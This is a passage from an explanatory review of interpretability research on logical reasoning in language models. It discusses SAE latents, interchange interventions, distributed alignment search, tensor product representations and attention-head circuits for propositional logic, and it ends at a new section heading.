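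Some of the counterexamples are open to dispute. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, a speaker works out which of a car's tyres is low by checking the recommended pressure, which looks like practical reasoning. Several paraphrases keep a passage's conclusion but drop the deliberation, so a latent for planning could reasonably not activate on them. Gemini also made the final judgement on each latent. Running the same procedure on latents for simpler properties would show how often a search of this length finds counterexamples even to correct descriptions.

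In a final, small steering study, the researchers amplified three of the highest-ranked latents in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, by twice the highest activation each had reached on the solutions. Without steering, the model got 26.7 per cent of AIME questions right and 37.9 per cent of the questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. With steering, the scores were 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent on AIME, and 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent on GPQA.

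Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but two of the three latents lowered the GPQA score below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. At that point the model was probably often failing to give a usable answer. A push this strong damages a model whether or not the latent is involved in reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about what these latents normally do.

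### Why a sparsity penalty favours a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect latents that detect cues. They use a simplified SAE whose directions are all perpendicular. Under the usual penalty on total strength, an activation that extends by an amount x along a direction receives the strength

max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

with the sign of x, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Anything smaller than λ/2 becomes zero, so one large component survives where many small ones disappear.

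Suppose that solutions always contain "wait", which adds 1 along a single direction. The rest of the reasoning varies between solutions and is spread over 100 other directions. Its total length is also about 1, so its component along each is typically about 0.1. If λ is 0.4, the SAE records "wait" with a strength of 0.8. Most of the other components are below 0.2 and become zero, which leaves about 1 per cent of their combined squared length. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected remainder shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, if the total length and the penalty stay the same.

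The result depends on the assumption that reasoning is scattered at random over many directions. If every deduction had a component along one shared direction, the SAE would keep that component just as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE could miss reasoning that takes a different form each time, but it does not show that models represent reasoning this way. The researchers present it only as motivation for their experiments.

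### Are the criteria too strict?

One could reply to Ma and colleagues that cues and reasoning normally occur together, and that a model may use the cue as part of the reasoning. "Wait" often comes before a correction, so a latent that detects it might help start the correction. The negation latent that Nguyen and colleagues found in Gemma 3-4B shows that a latent can both detect a word and play a causal role. The insertion test would classify it as driven by words, yet it controls whether the model's translations are negated.

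The comparison is limited because "not" itself negates a sentence, whereas "therefore" can introduce a conclusion that does not follow. A latent for "therefore" may indicate that the writer is claiming to draw a conclusion. To show that it represents deduction, we would need evidence that it responds to the inference and not just to the claim. The three criteria test the stronger claim that a latent represents deduction, and the candidates fail that test.

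Ma and colleagues accept much of the reply. They do not treat verbal patterns and reasoning as opposites, and they say their results do not rule out latents that respond to both, or reasoning spread over many latents. Their selection method also favours latents that distinguish solutions in general from web text, so a latent for one specific step, such as carrying a digit, might be active in too few passages to reach the top 100. The candidates they did find also depend heavily on the choice of text. In the Gemma 3 models, the lists from the two collections of solutions shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 latents.

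### Which tests AlgoTrace's vectors have faced

Ma and colleagues mostly study which inputs activate a latent, while Lippl and colleagues mostly study how a vector affects the output.

| Test | SAE latents | AlgoTrace vectors |
|---|---|---|
| More active on reasoning than on ordinary text | Passed, because researchers selected them for it | Not tested |
| Unaffected by reasoning words inserted into ordinary text | 10 to 55 per cent passed in the main configurations | Not tested |
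| Withstands paraphrases and matched non-reasoning text | None of 248 passed | Not tested |
| Steering | Three latents, one strength; accuracy fell or stayed the same | Six vectors, many settings; the expected text became more common |

The controls that Lippl and colleagues ran with promoted tokens show that a vector does more to the output than raise the scores of certain words. They do not fill the second row, because they do not show whether words such as "closest" are enough to place an activation in the nearest-neighbour cluster when nobody is planning a route. In the last row, the studies also measured different things. Ma and colleagues measured whether answers were right but not how the reasoning changed, and Lippl and colleagues did the opposite on the route problems.

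Tests of ordinary function vectors hint at how AlgoTrace's vectors might perform when the wording or format changes. Nadaf used eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" or "antonym(X) =", and extracted vectors with one template and applied them with another. For the tasks that worked best, accuracy in a Llama model fell by less than 10 percentage points. But every template contained a word that identified the task, and the answer was always the next word or phrase.

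Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for the same relation from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and asked about "salty". The antonym vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French questions promoted pieces of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

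Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads whose outputs for the same relation were similar in every format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, but their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors in a matching format. In each of four models, the five most consistent heads included none of the top five by the function-vector rule, which selects the heads that most affect the output.

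AlgoTrace uses the function-vector rule, so its vectors may likewise mix a step with the notation of the solutions they came from, such as city numbers joined by arrows. The vectors for the first and last node are evidence against this, because they came from short questions and still worked inside a long solution. Researchers could test the nearest-neighbour vector by presenting the distances as a table, replacing the numbered cities with named shops, and checking whether the same vector still makes the model choose the closest shop.

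## Replacing internal states to test a proposed algorithm

An interchange intervention tests a prediction about the exact output for each pair of inputs, which is stricter than predicting, as a steering experiment does, that some kind of output will become more common. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then takes the part of an activation thought to carry one of those variables in one run of the model and copies it into another run. The output should then change as it would if the same variable were replaced in the algorithm.

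In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned swapping internal states into a general method for testing a proposed algorithm. They state an algorithm, search for places in the network that might carry the algorithm's variables, and test each candidate with swaps. If every swap in the network has the same effect as the matching swap in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that stays correct when someone changes the network's internal states. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two and stores their sum at one location. Copying the contents of that location from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 should then give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the network does not use the contents of that location, even if a probe can read the sum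 there. An output of 15 would suggest that the location carries the total of all three numbers.

### A worked case

Suppose a model evaluates "(A and B) or C", and a researcher thinks it first computes V = A AND B and then V OR C. In the base run, A = 1 and B = C = 0, so V is 0 and the output is false. In the source run, A = B = 1 and C = 0, so V is 1. The researcher copies the internal state thought to carry V from the source run into the base run. If the model uses the proposed algorithm, it now combines V = 1 with C = 0, so its output should change to true, even though the formula is false for the base run's inputs.

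If the output does turn true, the hypothesis has passed one test, but several rivals would have passed it too. The copied part might carry B alone, or the final answer. It might also carry B OR C, because a model can compute the same formula as (A OR C) AND (B OR C). Two more source runs, with the same base run, separate all four:

| Source run | If the part carries A AND B | If it carries B | If it carries B OR C | If it carries the final answer |
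|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 | true | true | true | true |
| A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 | false | true | true | false |
| A = 0, B = 0, C = 1 | false | false | true | true |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps where the model and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that each possible intervention has the same effect in the model as in the algorithm.

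Scores below 1 should be compared with a baseline. The example has 8 inputs, so there are 64 pairs of base and source runs. The algorithm predicts a changed output in only 12 of these pairs, because the output is true whatever V is when C = 1 in the base run, and V has the same value in both runs in many of the other pairs. Copying something that has no effect would therefore score 52 out of 64, or 81 per cent.

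Even a perfect score does not show that the model has computed V. Suppose the copied part carries A and B separately, and a later layer combines them. Copying both operands then has the same effect as copying their AND in all 64 pairs. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to check whether a smaller piece of the copied part carries A without B.

### Distributed alignment search

A model may spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping whole neurons can miss it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes the AND of two inputs. Its two hidden neurons are

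h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and its output is true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

The network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, so neuron h₁ carries a mix of both inputs. Copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays false, though changing the first input to 1 should have made it true. If the hidden values are first rotated back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals x₁ exactly, and copying that coordinate raises the sum to 1.88.

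In a real model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), which Yoon and colleagues used on negated questions, finds one by training while the model's weights stay fixed. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates both activations, copies a chosen set of coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the model. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates set aside for activity that is not part of the algorithm. The restriction to rotations matters because unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm.

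Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z), and should answer "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for "w = x" and "y = z" with an IIA of up to 100 per cent, compared with at most 73 per cent for groups of whole neurons. The researchers then searched inside the "w = x" subspace for a smaller one that carried the identity of w, but the best they found scored about 51 per cent, no better than chance. The layer therefore seems to hold the result of the comparison and not just the objects compared.

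The result was different for BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The researchers trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. "A man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car", but when both sentences contain "not", the second implies the first. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, and it reverses the second variable when there is a negation. In layer 9, the two variables together reached an IIA of 100 per cent. But the subspace for whether the first word implies the second could be split into parts that carried the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent.

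Geiger and colleagues conclude that the apparent representation of implication was a "data structure" holding two words, and that later layers worked out the relation between them. Without the second search, a perfect score would have suggested that BERT had already computed the relation in layer 9.

The researchers computed all of these scores on the same data they used to train the rotations and reported the best of three attempts, so the scores may be somewhat high. They also tried DAS on networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layer was far larger than their 16-number input, because these had more accidental structure to exploit. The same risk applies to language models because their activations have thousands of dimensions.

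### Boolean variables in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to a large general-purpose language model in *Interpretability at Scale*, and they knew of no earlier attempt to do so. They studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Alpaca was current at the time but is weak by today's standards. The prompt gave a lower and an upper price, and Alpaca had to answer yes only if a third price lay between them. It answered correctly 85 per cent of the time when the two limits were $2.50 to $7.50 apart.

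The researchers wrote down four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly, and trained DAS for each. Their version of DAS also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. The scores below are the highest over all the layers and token positions they tried:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
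| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as a unit | 72% | about 60% |

The "left boundary" algorithm describes the same computation as "left and right boundary" but specifies only one of the two comparisons. Together, these two results support the idea that Alpaca computes two yes-or-no values and takes their AND. Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates the result a little, but even at a single token position in layer 10, the IIA for the two comparisons was 83 per cent with the learned rotation and 53 per cent with a random one.

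The low scores for the other two algorithms are less informative. Wu and colleagues copied activations only at tokens from the price onwards, but the limits appear earlier in the prompt. If Alpaca represented the bracket at those earlier tokens, later layers could retrieve it again through attention, and a swap at the price would have little effect. The researchers warn that failing to find a variable does not prove that the model lacks it.

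They then tested whether the rotations still worked when the prompt changed. A rotation trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 94 per cent on that range and 95 per cent on the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The IIA for the two comparisons was 83 per cent when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In that last test, the scores fell mainly in the top layers at the final token, where the model is presumably preparing a particular word.

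A control experiment on a copy of LLaMA with random weights shows why these tests matter. DAS reached an IIA of up to 69 per cent on this model, compared with the 66 per cent that always giving the most common answer would have scored. DAS could also find subspaces that made the random model produce "dog" and "give" in place of "yes" and "no". On the changed prompts, however, the random model's IIA fell to zero, so the subspaces in the trained Alpaca reflect something the model learned in training.

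On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the IIA was still 71 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer.

Each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions, or a few hundred directions rather than one. Each held the outcome of one comparison, which is an input to the AND. The experiments do not identify which weights compare the digits or which combine the two outcomes.

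### Patching along a dormant direction

DAS looks for a subspace whose replacement changes the output as predicted, but a replacement can do this without carrying any variable that the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. To copy an activation along a single direction v of length 1, the researcher computes

h_new = h_base + (p_source − p_base)v

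where p is how far each activation extends along v. The copy works as intended if v carries the variable. It can also appear to work if v is a mixture of two unrelated directions.

A two-number activation is enough to show the problem. Suppose the first number is 1 in the source run and 0 in the base run, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second number can change the output, but it is 0 in both runs, so it plays no part in telling the two inputs apart. Now let v point halfway between the two, so that v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The source activation (1, 0) extends 1/√2 along v and the base activation (0, 0) extends 0, which gives

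h_new = (0, 0) + (1/√2)(1/√2, 1/√2) = (0.5, 0.5)

The second number has gone from 0 to 0.5, a value it had in neither run, and this may be enough to change the output. Any such change would come only from mixing the two numbers, because copying the whole source activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged, as would copying either number alone.

MLP layers offer many chances for this to happen. They usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the matrix that writes their output must map many directions of neuron activity to zero. Activity along these directions can differ between two inputs without affecting the rest of the model. If changing activity along some other direction can shift the output as intended, DAS can combine the two directions. The researchers argue that when two components communicate a feature, nearly every MLP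 layer between them is likely to contain such a subspace.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where a model completes a sentence with one of two names. According to earlier work, one MLP layer contributes almost nothing to this task, yet DAS found a direction there that seemed to carry the positions of the names. The layer might really contain two subspaces for this information whose effects normally cancel, but they consider that implausible because the same coincidence would have to occur in layer after layer.

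They do not reject the method. In the same task they found a direction that does carry the positions of the names, and they confirmed its role with experiments that tested more than its overall effect on the output. They also argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem than patches inside an MLP. The Alpaca study patched the residual stream, so it is less vulnerable, though not immune.

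Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the test for illusions can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but agree that the examples have advanced the field.

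The dispute is partly about what to call such cases. A useful direction may well include a part that has no effect downstream, and that alone is not a good reason to reject it. But the arithmetic of the two-number example holds under any definition, so a successful swap along one direction does not by itself show that the model normally uses that direction. A simple check is to copy the whole activation at the same place. If copying the whole activation has no effect but copying only its component along v does, the researcher needs a reason to believe that two real effects normally cancel.

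### Which proposition is in which position

Each variable in these studies had one place in an algorithm. Logical text also requires a model to keep track of each proposition's position. "If P, then Q" and "if Q, then P" contain the same propositions but mean different things. Suppose a model represented each sentence by adding one vector for each proposition, with (1, 2) for P and (3, 1) for Q. Both sentences would be represented as (4, 3), because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

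Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, since the model has to bind each element to its position. Giving "P as the condition" and "P as the consequence" separate directions is one solution, but then the model needs a new direction for every combination, and what it has learned about P in one position doesn't help with P in another.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test whether models use a more systematic solution, the tensor product representation, which co-author Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. Each element of a sentence, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table containing the product of every entry of f with every entry of r. The sum of these tables represents the sentence.

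If the role vectors are (1, 0) for the condition and (0, 1) for the consequence, each role gets its own column:

| Sentence | Column for the condition | Column for the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "If P, then Q" | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| "If Q, then P" | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

The two sentences now have different representations, even though they use the same vectors for P and Q. Role vectors inside a network would not be this simple, so each column would contain a mix of fillers. A linear operation can still recover each filler exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

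McCoy and colleagues add a matrix W and a constant vector b, which turn the table into an activation of the right size:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Because W is linear, each pair of filler and role contributes a fixed vector, W(f ⊗ r), and the activation is still a sum of directions. But each pair's direction is determined by one vector for the filler and one for the role. If models work this way, "the direction for P" is an incomplete description because it omits P's position.

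### Replacing the model's representation with the formula

To test the idea, the researchers first choose the fillers and roles by hand. They then train the vectors f and r, the matrix W and the constant b so that the formula's output matches the model's activations as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the model's activations with that output and count how often the model still gives the correct answer.

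The first tests used small networks that manipulate lists of up to six letters. One type reads a list, encodes it as a single vector, and writes the list backwards. When the roles counted each letter's position from both ends, the formula's vectors led to the correct output at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten copies of this network. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that writes the last letter first. Counting only from the left worked poorly, as did giving all letters the same role. Because the formula fails with some choices of roles, these results give some evidence of how the network arranges the information.

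The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. The arithmetic problems had the form a × b + c or a + b × c, with whole numbers from −9 to 9. The logic problems were syllogisms. For example, given the premises "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", the model should pick "No gamblers are polite agents" from a list of four conclusions. The other four tasks involved computer code and changes to English sentences.

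The researchers fitted a separate formula for each of the model's 25 layers, counting the embedding layer. They assumed that each token's activation encodes that token and all earlier ones, and that the role of each encoded token combines its own position with the current token's position. In a syllogism, a position might be "the quantifier in the third conclusion". In arithmetic, a position also includes which operators have appeared so far and whether a number is negative. The researchers then replaced the activations of every token in the problem, in all layers at once.

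| | Arithmetic | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS's own accuracy | above 96% | 76% |
| Loss of accuracy with the formula | 2.4 points | less than 2.4 points |
| Number of roles, task-specific scheme | 185 | 1,772 |
| Number of roles, word-order scheme | 94 | 1,956 |

McCoy and colleagues compared this scheme with four others. One gave every word the same role, one used only word order, and two assumed that each token's activation holds that token alone. The task-specific scheme did best on all six tasks. For syllogisms it beat the word-order scheme with fewer roles, so its advantage there cannot come from having more numbers to fit. For arithmetic it had almost twice as many roles, so the extra numbers may explain its advantage.

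The formula is short, but it has 14.4 million fitted weights per layer, because the matrix W maps 5,000 numbers (100 for each filler times 50 for each role) to 2,880. The accuracy figures also measure how often the answers are correct, not how often they match GPT-OSS's own answers. On syllogisms, where the model is wrong about a quarter of the time, the formula could reach a similar score while getting different problems right.

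Another experiment by McCoy and colleagues shows that a substitute can work better than the original. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the network reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences from the real activations and 96 per cent from the formula's approximations. They take this as evidence that the model follows the formula's structure imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise. Whatever the cause, a formula can preserve behaviour without accurately reproducing the activations.

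### New combinations and edits

A formula with so many weights might simply store a separate vector for each pair of filler and role. To test this, the researchers fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as particular nouns in particular positions, and then tried it on problems that contained them. If the model had an unrelated vector for each pair, the fitted data would give no information about the missing vectors. The best strategy would be to guess which leftover filler belonged in which empty position, which succeeds half the time when two pairs are missing.

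On the problems used to tune the fitting, with two missing pairs, accuracy was 94 per cent for syllogisms and 43 per cent for arithmetic. In the final tests, with several pairs missing, accuracy was clearly above the guessing rate on every task except arithmetic. So there is good evidence that GPT-OSS combines fillers and roles systematically for these syllogisms, which all followed a restricted set of templates, but only weak evidence for arithmetic.

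The formula also predicts how to edit an activation. To change one filler into another, the researchers subtract the vector for the old pair and add the vector for the new one:

E_new = E − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

Here E is the model's real activation, so the edit leaves everything else in it unchanged. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits that changed a number and edits that swapped the positions of two numbers each worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Over 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. These results make it hard to argue that GPT-OSS ignores the structure in the formula, even in arithmetic, where the test with missing pairs failed.

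Each token's activation also holds information about earlier tokens, so a full edit changes many activations. When the researchers edited only the activation at the token in question, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but moving an element to a new position worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over later tokens.

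An edit might move a word based only on its position in the text, regardless of grammar. The researchers tested this with pairs such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, an edit can move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change differs. For sentences like these, edits succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on the sentence type they were made for and at most 7 per cent on the other. In sentences with relative clauses, edits made for one type worked on the other up to 61 per cent of the time, so word order seems to play some part too.

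### What the formula leaves to the model

The formula adds up one term for each pair, and no term depends on the values of two numbers at once. Its output can therefore encode a and b, but no weighted sum of that output equals a × b, for the same reason that no weighted sum of two yes-or-no inputs equals their AND. In a problem such as 7 + −6 × 3, the substitute activations encode the numbers and their positions, but the product −18 can't be recovered from them with a weighted sum.

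GPT-OSS still answers most of these problems correctly. The researchers replaced activations only up to the point where the model begins to write, so the model must do the multiplication and addition itself after that. This shows that it can work from the operands alone. In an ordinary run, it may compute the product earlier, while reading the problem, but the substitution would erase any result computed then.

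McCoy and colleagues say they describe the structure of the representations, not how the network produces them, and they leave to future work how later parts of the network process that structure. For syllogisms, the formula specifies how "all", "no" and the nouns of the premises are arranged in the activations, but the rule for drawing a conclusion from two premises lies in weights that the study does not examine.

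## Tracing the components that solve logic problems

With McCoy and colleagues' formula, the model still has to draw a conclusion from two premises. Circuit researchers try to identify the attention heads and MLPs that perform this kind of inference. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

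The usual search patches one head at a time, from a run on an altered prompt with a different answer into a run on the original prompt. The researcher records D, the logit of the altered prompt's answer minus the logit of the original answer. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, turn this into a score:

score = (D after the patch − D on the original prompt) / (D on the altered prompt − D on the original prompt)

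A head scores 0 if patching it changes nothing, and 1 if patching it fully shifts the model's output to the altered prompt's answer. The heads with high scores form the candidate circuit.

This patch tests whether a head is necessary for the original answer. To test whether the whole circuit is sufficient, the researcher runs the original prompt with every head outside the circuit fixed at its value from the altered prompt. The circuit is sufficient if the model still gives the original answer.

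A circuit can pass both tests without being specific to logic, because the model may use the same components for everything. A circuit is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than on other tasks. It is consistent if the same components matter on most examples of the task.

### Four kinds of attention head

Hong and colleagues used short problems with two rules. In one, A or B implies C, and D implies E. A and D are true, B is false, and the question asks about C. After a few solved examples in the prompt, the model should begin its answer with the fact that settles the question, "A is true". If the question asks about E instead, the answer should begin with D. The researchers focused on the answer's first letter because the model has to find the right rule and fact before writing it.

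Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof for about 83 per cent of the problems with "or". Its circuit had 13 attention heads of four kinds:

| Kind of head | Number | Layers | Where it attends | Gap without these heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | 19–23 | From the letter in the question to the rule that ends in that letter | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | 3 | 20–24 | From the last token before the answer back to the question | −0.40 |
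| Fact-processing | 4 | 24–26 | From the last token to the relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | 2 | 28–30 | From the last token to the letter the model should write | −1.11 |

The last column shows the sufficiency test's results, with the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers given as a share of the normal gap. The share was 0.94 with all 13 heads and −1 with none. At −1, the wrong answer's logit was ahead by as much as the right answer's normally is. Mistral-7B had the same four kinds of head, and its circuit reached 0.98.

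The researchers used further patches to check what the heads do. A head's attention depends on how well a "query" vector at the current token matches a "key" vector at each earlier token. The researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and copied only the keys in that part of the prompt. This was most disruptive at the rule-locating heads, as expected if those heads find a rule by matching queries to keys. When the researchers swapped the truth values of A and B instead, the keys that mattered in Mistral were those of its fact-processing heads. The new truth values affected the decision heads only through information that earlier heads had moved to the last token.

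The sufficiency test covers less of the computation than the 94 per cent figure suggests. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so the earlier processing of rules and facts stays intact, and the MLPs run freely. The 13 heads are enough to carry the effect of the question to the answer, given the rest of the computation. The task also requires little logic. With "or", the model only has to find a letter that belongs to the right rule and is true, so the circuit performs a search and has no component that clearly computes OR.

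### Eleven rules and one changed fact

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) covered more of propositional logic in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their problems use 11 rules, including double negation, the distributive law, and De Morgan's law, which equates "not both A and B" with "not A or not B". They made 20,000 pairs of prompts in two versions, one with the facts first and one with the logical expression first. Of the 20,000 pairs, 9,523 take one step to solve. The other 10,477 take two because the model has to work out an intermediate variable. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had to answer "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning.

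The analysis covers only pairs in which a model solved both versions, so it can't show what happens when a model fails. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B solved both versions in 75.4 per cent of pairs and Qwen3-14B in 76.6 per cent, but Llama did so in only 38.4 per cent and Mistral in 35.1 per cent. A model that guessed at random would solve both versions in a quarter of pairs, so lucky guesses may make up a substantial part of the Llama and Mistral samples.

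To see when a model uses each part of a prompt, the researchers took one layer at a time and replaced the attention and MLP outputs for the facts, the expression or the query with the average output over the whole prompt. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. This order held in all four models, even when the expression came first, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text. Part of it is unavoidable, though, because a transformer produces its answer at the last position, and in any task the facts' contribution has to get there before the final layer. Chen and colleagues also found the same stages across different rules, so the stages can't explain how a model tells one rule from another.

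The next experiment followed a single fact. In the researchers' example, A is true, B is false, and C stands for "not A or not B". The altered version makes B true:

| Version | A | B | not A | not B | not A or not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true | false | false | true | true |
| Altered | true | true | false | false | false |

The researchers copied the residual stream at one token and one layer from the original run into the altered run, and measured how far the answer moved back towards "True". Copying moved the answer most at the token that gives the truth value in early layers, at the last token of the expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the query in late layers. Copying at other kinds of token had almost no effect.

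The copied activation could carry B, "not B" or the value of the whole expression, because all three change together in this pair. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model has computed "not A or not B" by the end of the expression. A third run, with A false and B true, would help to separate these possibilities, because it makes the expression true while B has the same value as in the altered version. The researchers could copy the activation at the end of the expression from that run into the altered one. The answer should stay "False" if the activation carries only B. If the answer changed to "True", the activation could carry either the result or both operands.

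Chen and colleagues used the other ordering, with the expression before the facts, to study how a model attaches truth values to variables. Over the middle layers, copying the truth-value tokens had less and less effect, while copying the tokens that name variables had more. They measured each effect as the shift in the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so the largest possible shift is 2. On two-step problems, the effect of the variable names peaked at about 0.41 in Qwen3-14B and 0.15 in Qwen3-8B, and it was weaker in Llama and Mistral. The researchers attribute this to attention heads that copy each truth value to the variable's place in the expression. That can't happen when the expression comes first, because a token can't receive information from later ones. The effect presumably comes from variable names later in the prompt.

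The truth-value tokens still had some effect in late layers, particularly on harder problems. Chen and colleagues compared each rule with others that take the same number of steps, and found an average correlation of 0.449 between a rule's difficulty and this late effect (p = 0.0004). Difficulty accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the late effect between rules. They suggest that a model keeps using the facts when it can't combine them all in one pass.

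They also sorted attention heads into three groups. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between clauses. Transmission heads gather information within a clause and pass it to the clause's last token. Fact-retrieval heads, mostly in middle and late layers, attend from the expression or the query back to "True" and "False". The researchers then replaced the outputs of the strongest heads in each group with their averages. In Qwen3-14B, with the facts first, the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one changed as follows:

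| Heads ablated | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Random heads outside the groups | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

The comparison with random heads confirms that the selected heads matter, but not that the labels describe what they do. The researchers had first selected heads whose ablation reduced support for the right answer, and drew the random ones from the rest. Chen and colleagues also say that ablating fact-retrieval heads consistently does at least as much harm as ablating transmission heads, but it does less in the first two columns. The results for the other model families were less clear. Llama's accuracy fell from 60.2 to about 55 per cent whichever group the researchers ablated, and even ablating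 random heads badly damaged Mistral.

### Changing the operator

Flipping B lets a researcher trace an operand through the model. To trace the operator, the researcher would instead keep A true and B false and change "not A or not B" to "not A and not B", which changes the answer from true to false. Chen and colleagues' pairs almost never change the operator. In 19,808 of the 20,000 pairs, only facts change. In the other 192, such as those with "A or not A", changing the facts cannot change the answer, so the researchers substituted a different expression, but they did not use these pairs to study operators. Copying operator tokens had almost no effect in their experiments because the operator was nearly always the same in both versions, so this result is not evidence that operators are unimportant.

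Hong and colleagues changed the operator in Gemma-2-27B, the largest of their three models. They kept one of the two facts true and the other false, and changed "A or B implies C" to "A and B implies C". The answer should then begin with the false fact, which shows why C doesn't follow, instead of the true fact, which proves C under "or". Many of the heads that responded to the change were moving and decision heads like those found earlier. Two heads in layer 23 also attended to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule, and they had the strongest direct effect of any heads on the decision heads.

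These two heads are good candidates for carrying an operation signal, much like the heads that respond to "not". The signal might mean "find a true fact" or "find a false fact", which later heads could act on without computing a truth table. A simpler possibility is that the signal indicates position. The researchers describe the facts as always set to "true" and "false". If that was also their order, the answer was always the first letter for "or" and the second for "and", so a position signal would have had the same effect. Repeating the test with A false and B true would settle this. Hong and colleagues call their study of the 27B model less exhaustive than the rest because of the computing required.

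### Choosing a fact and a rule at each step

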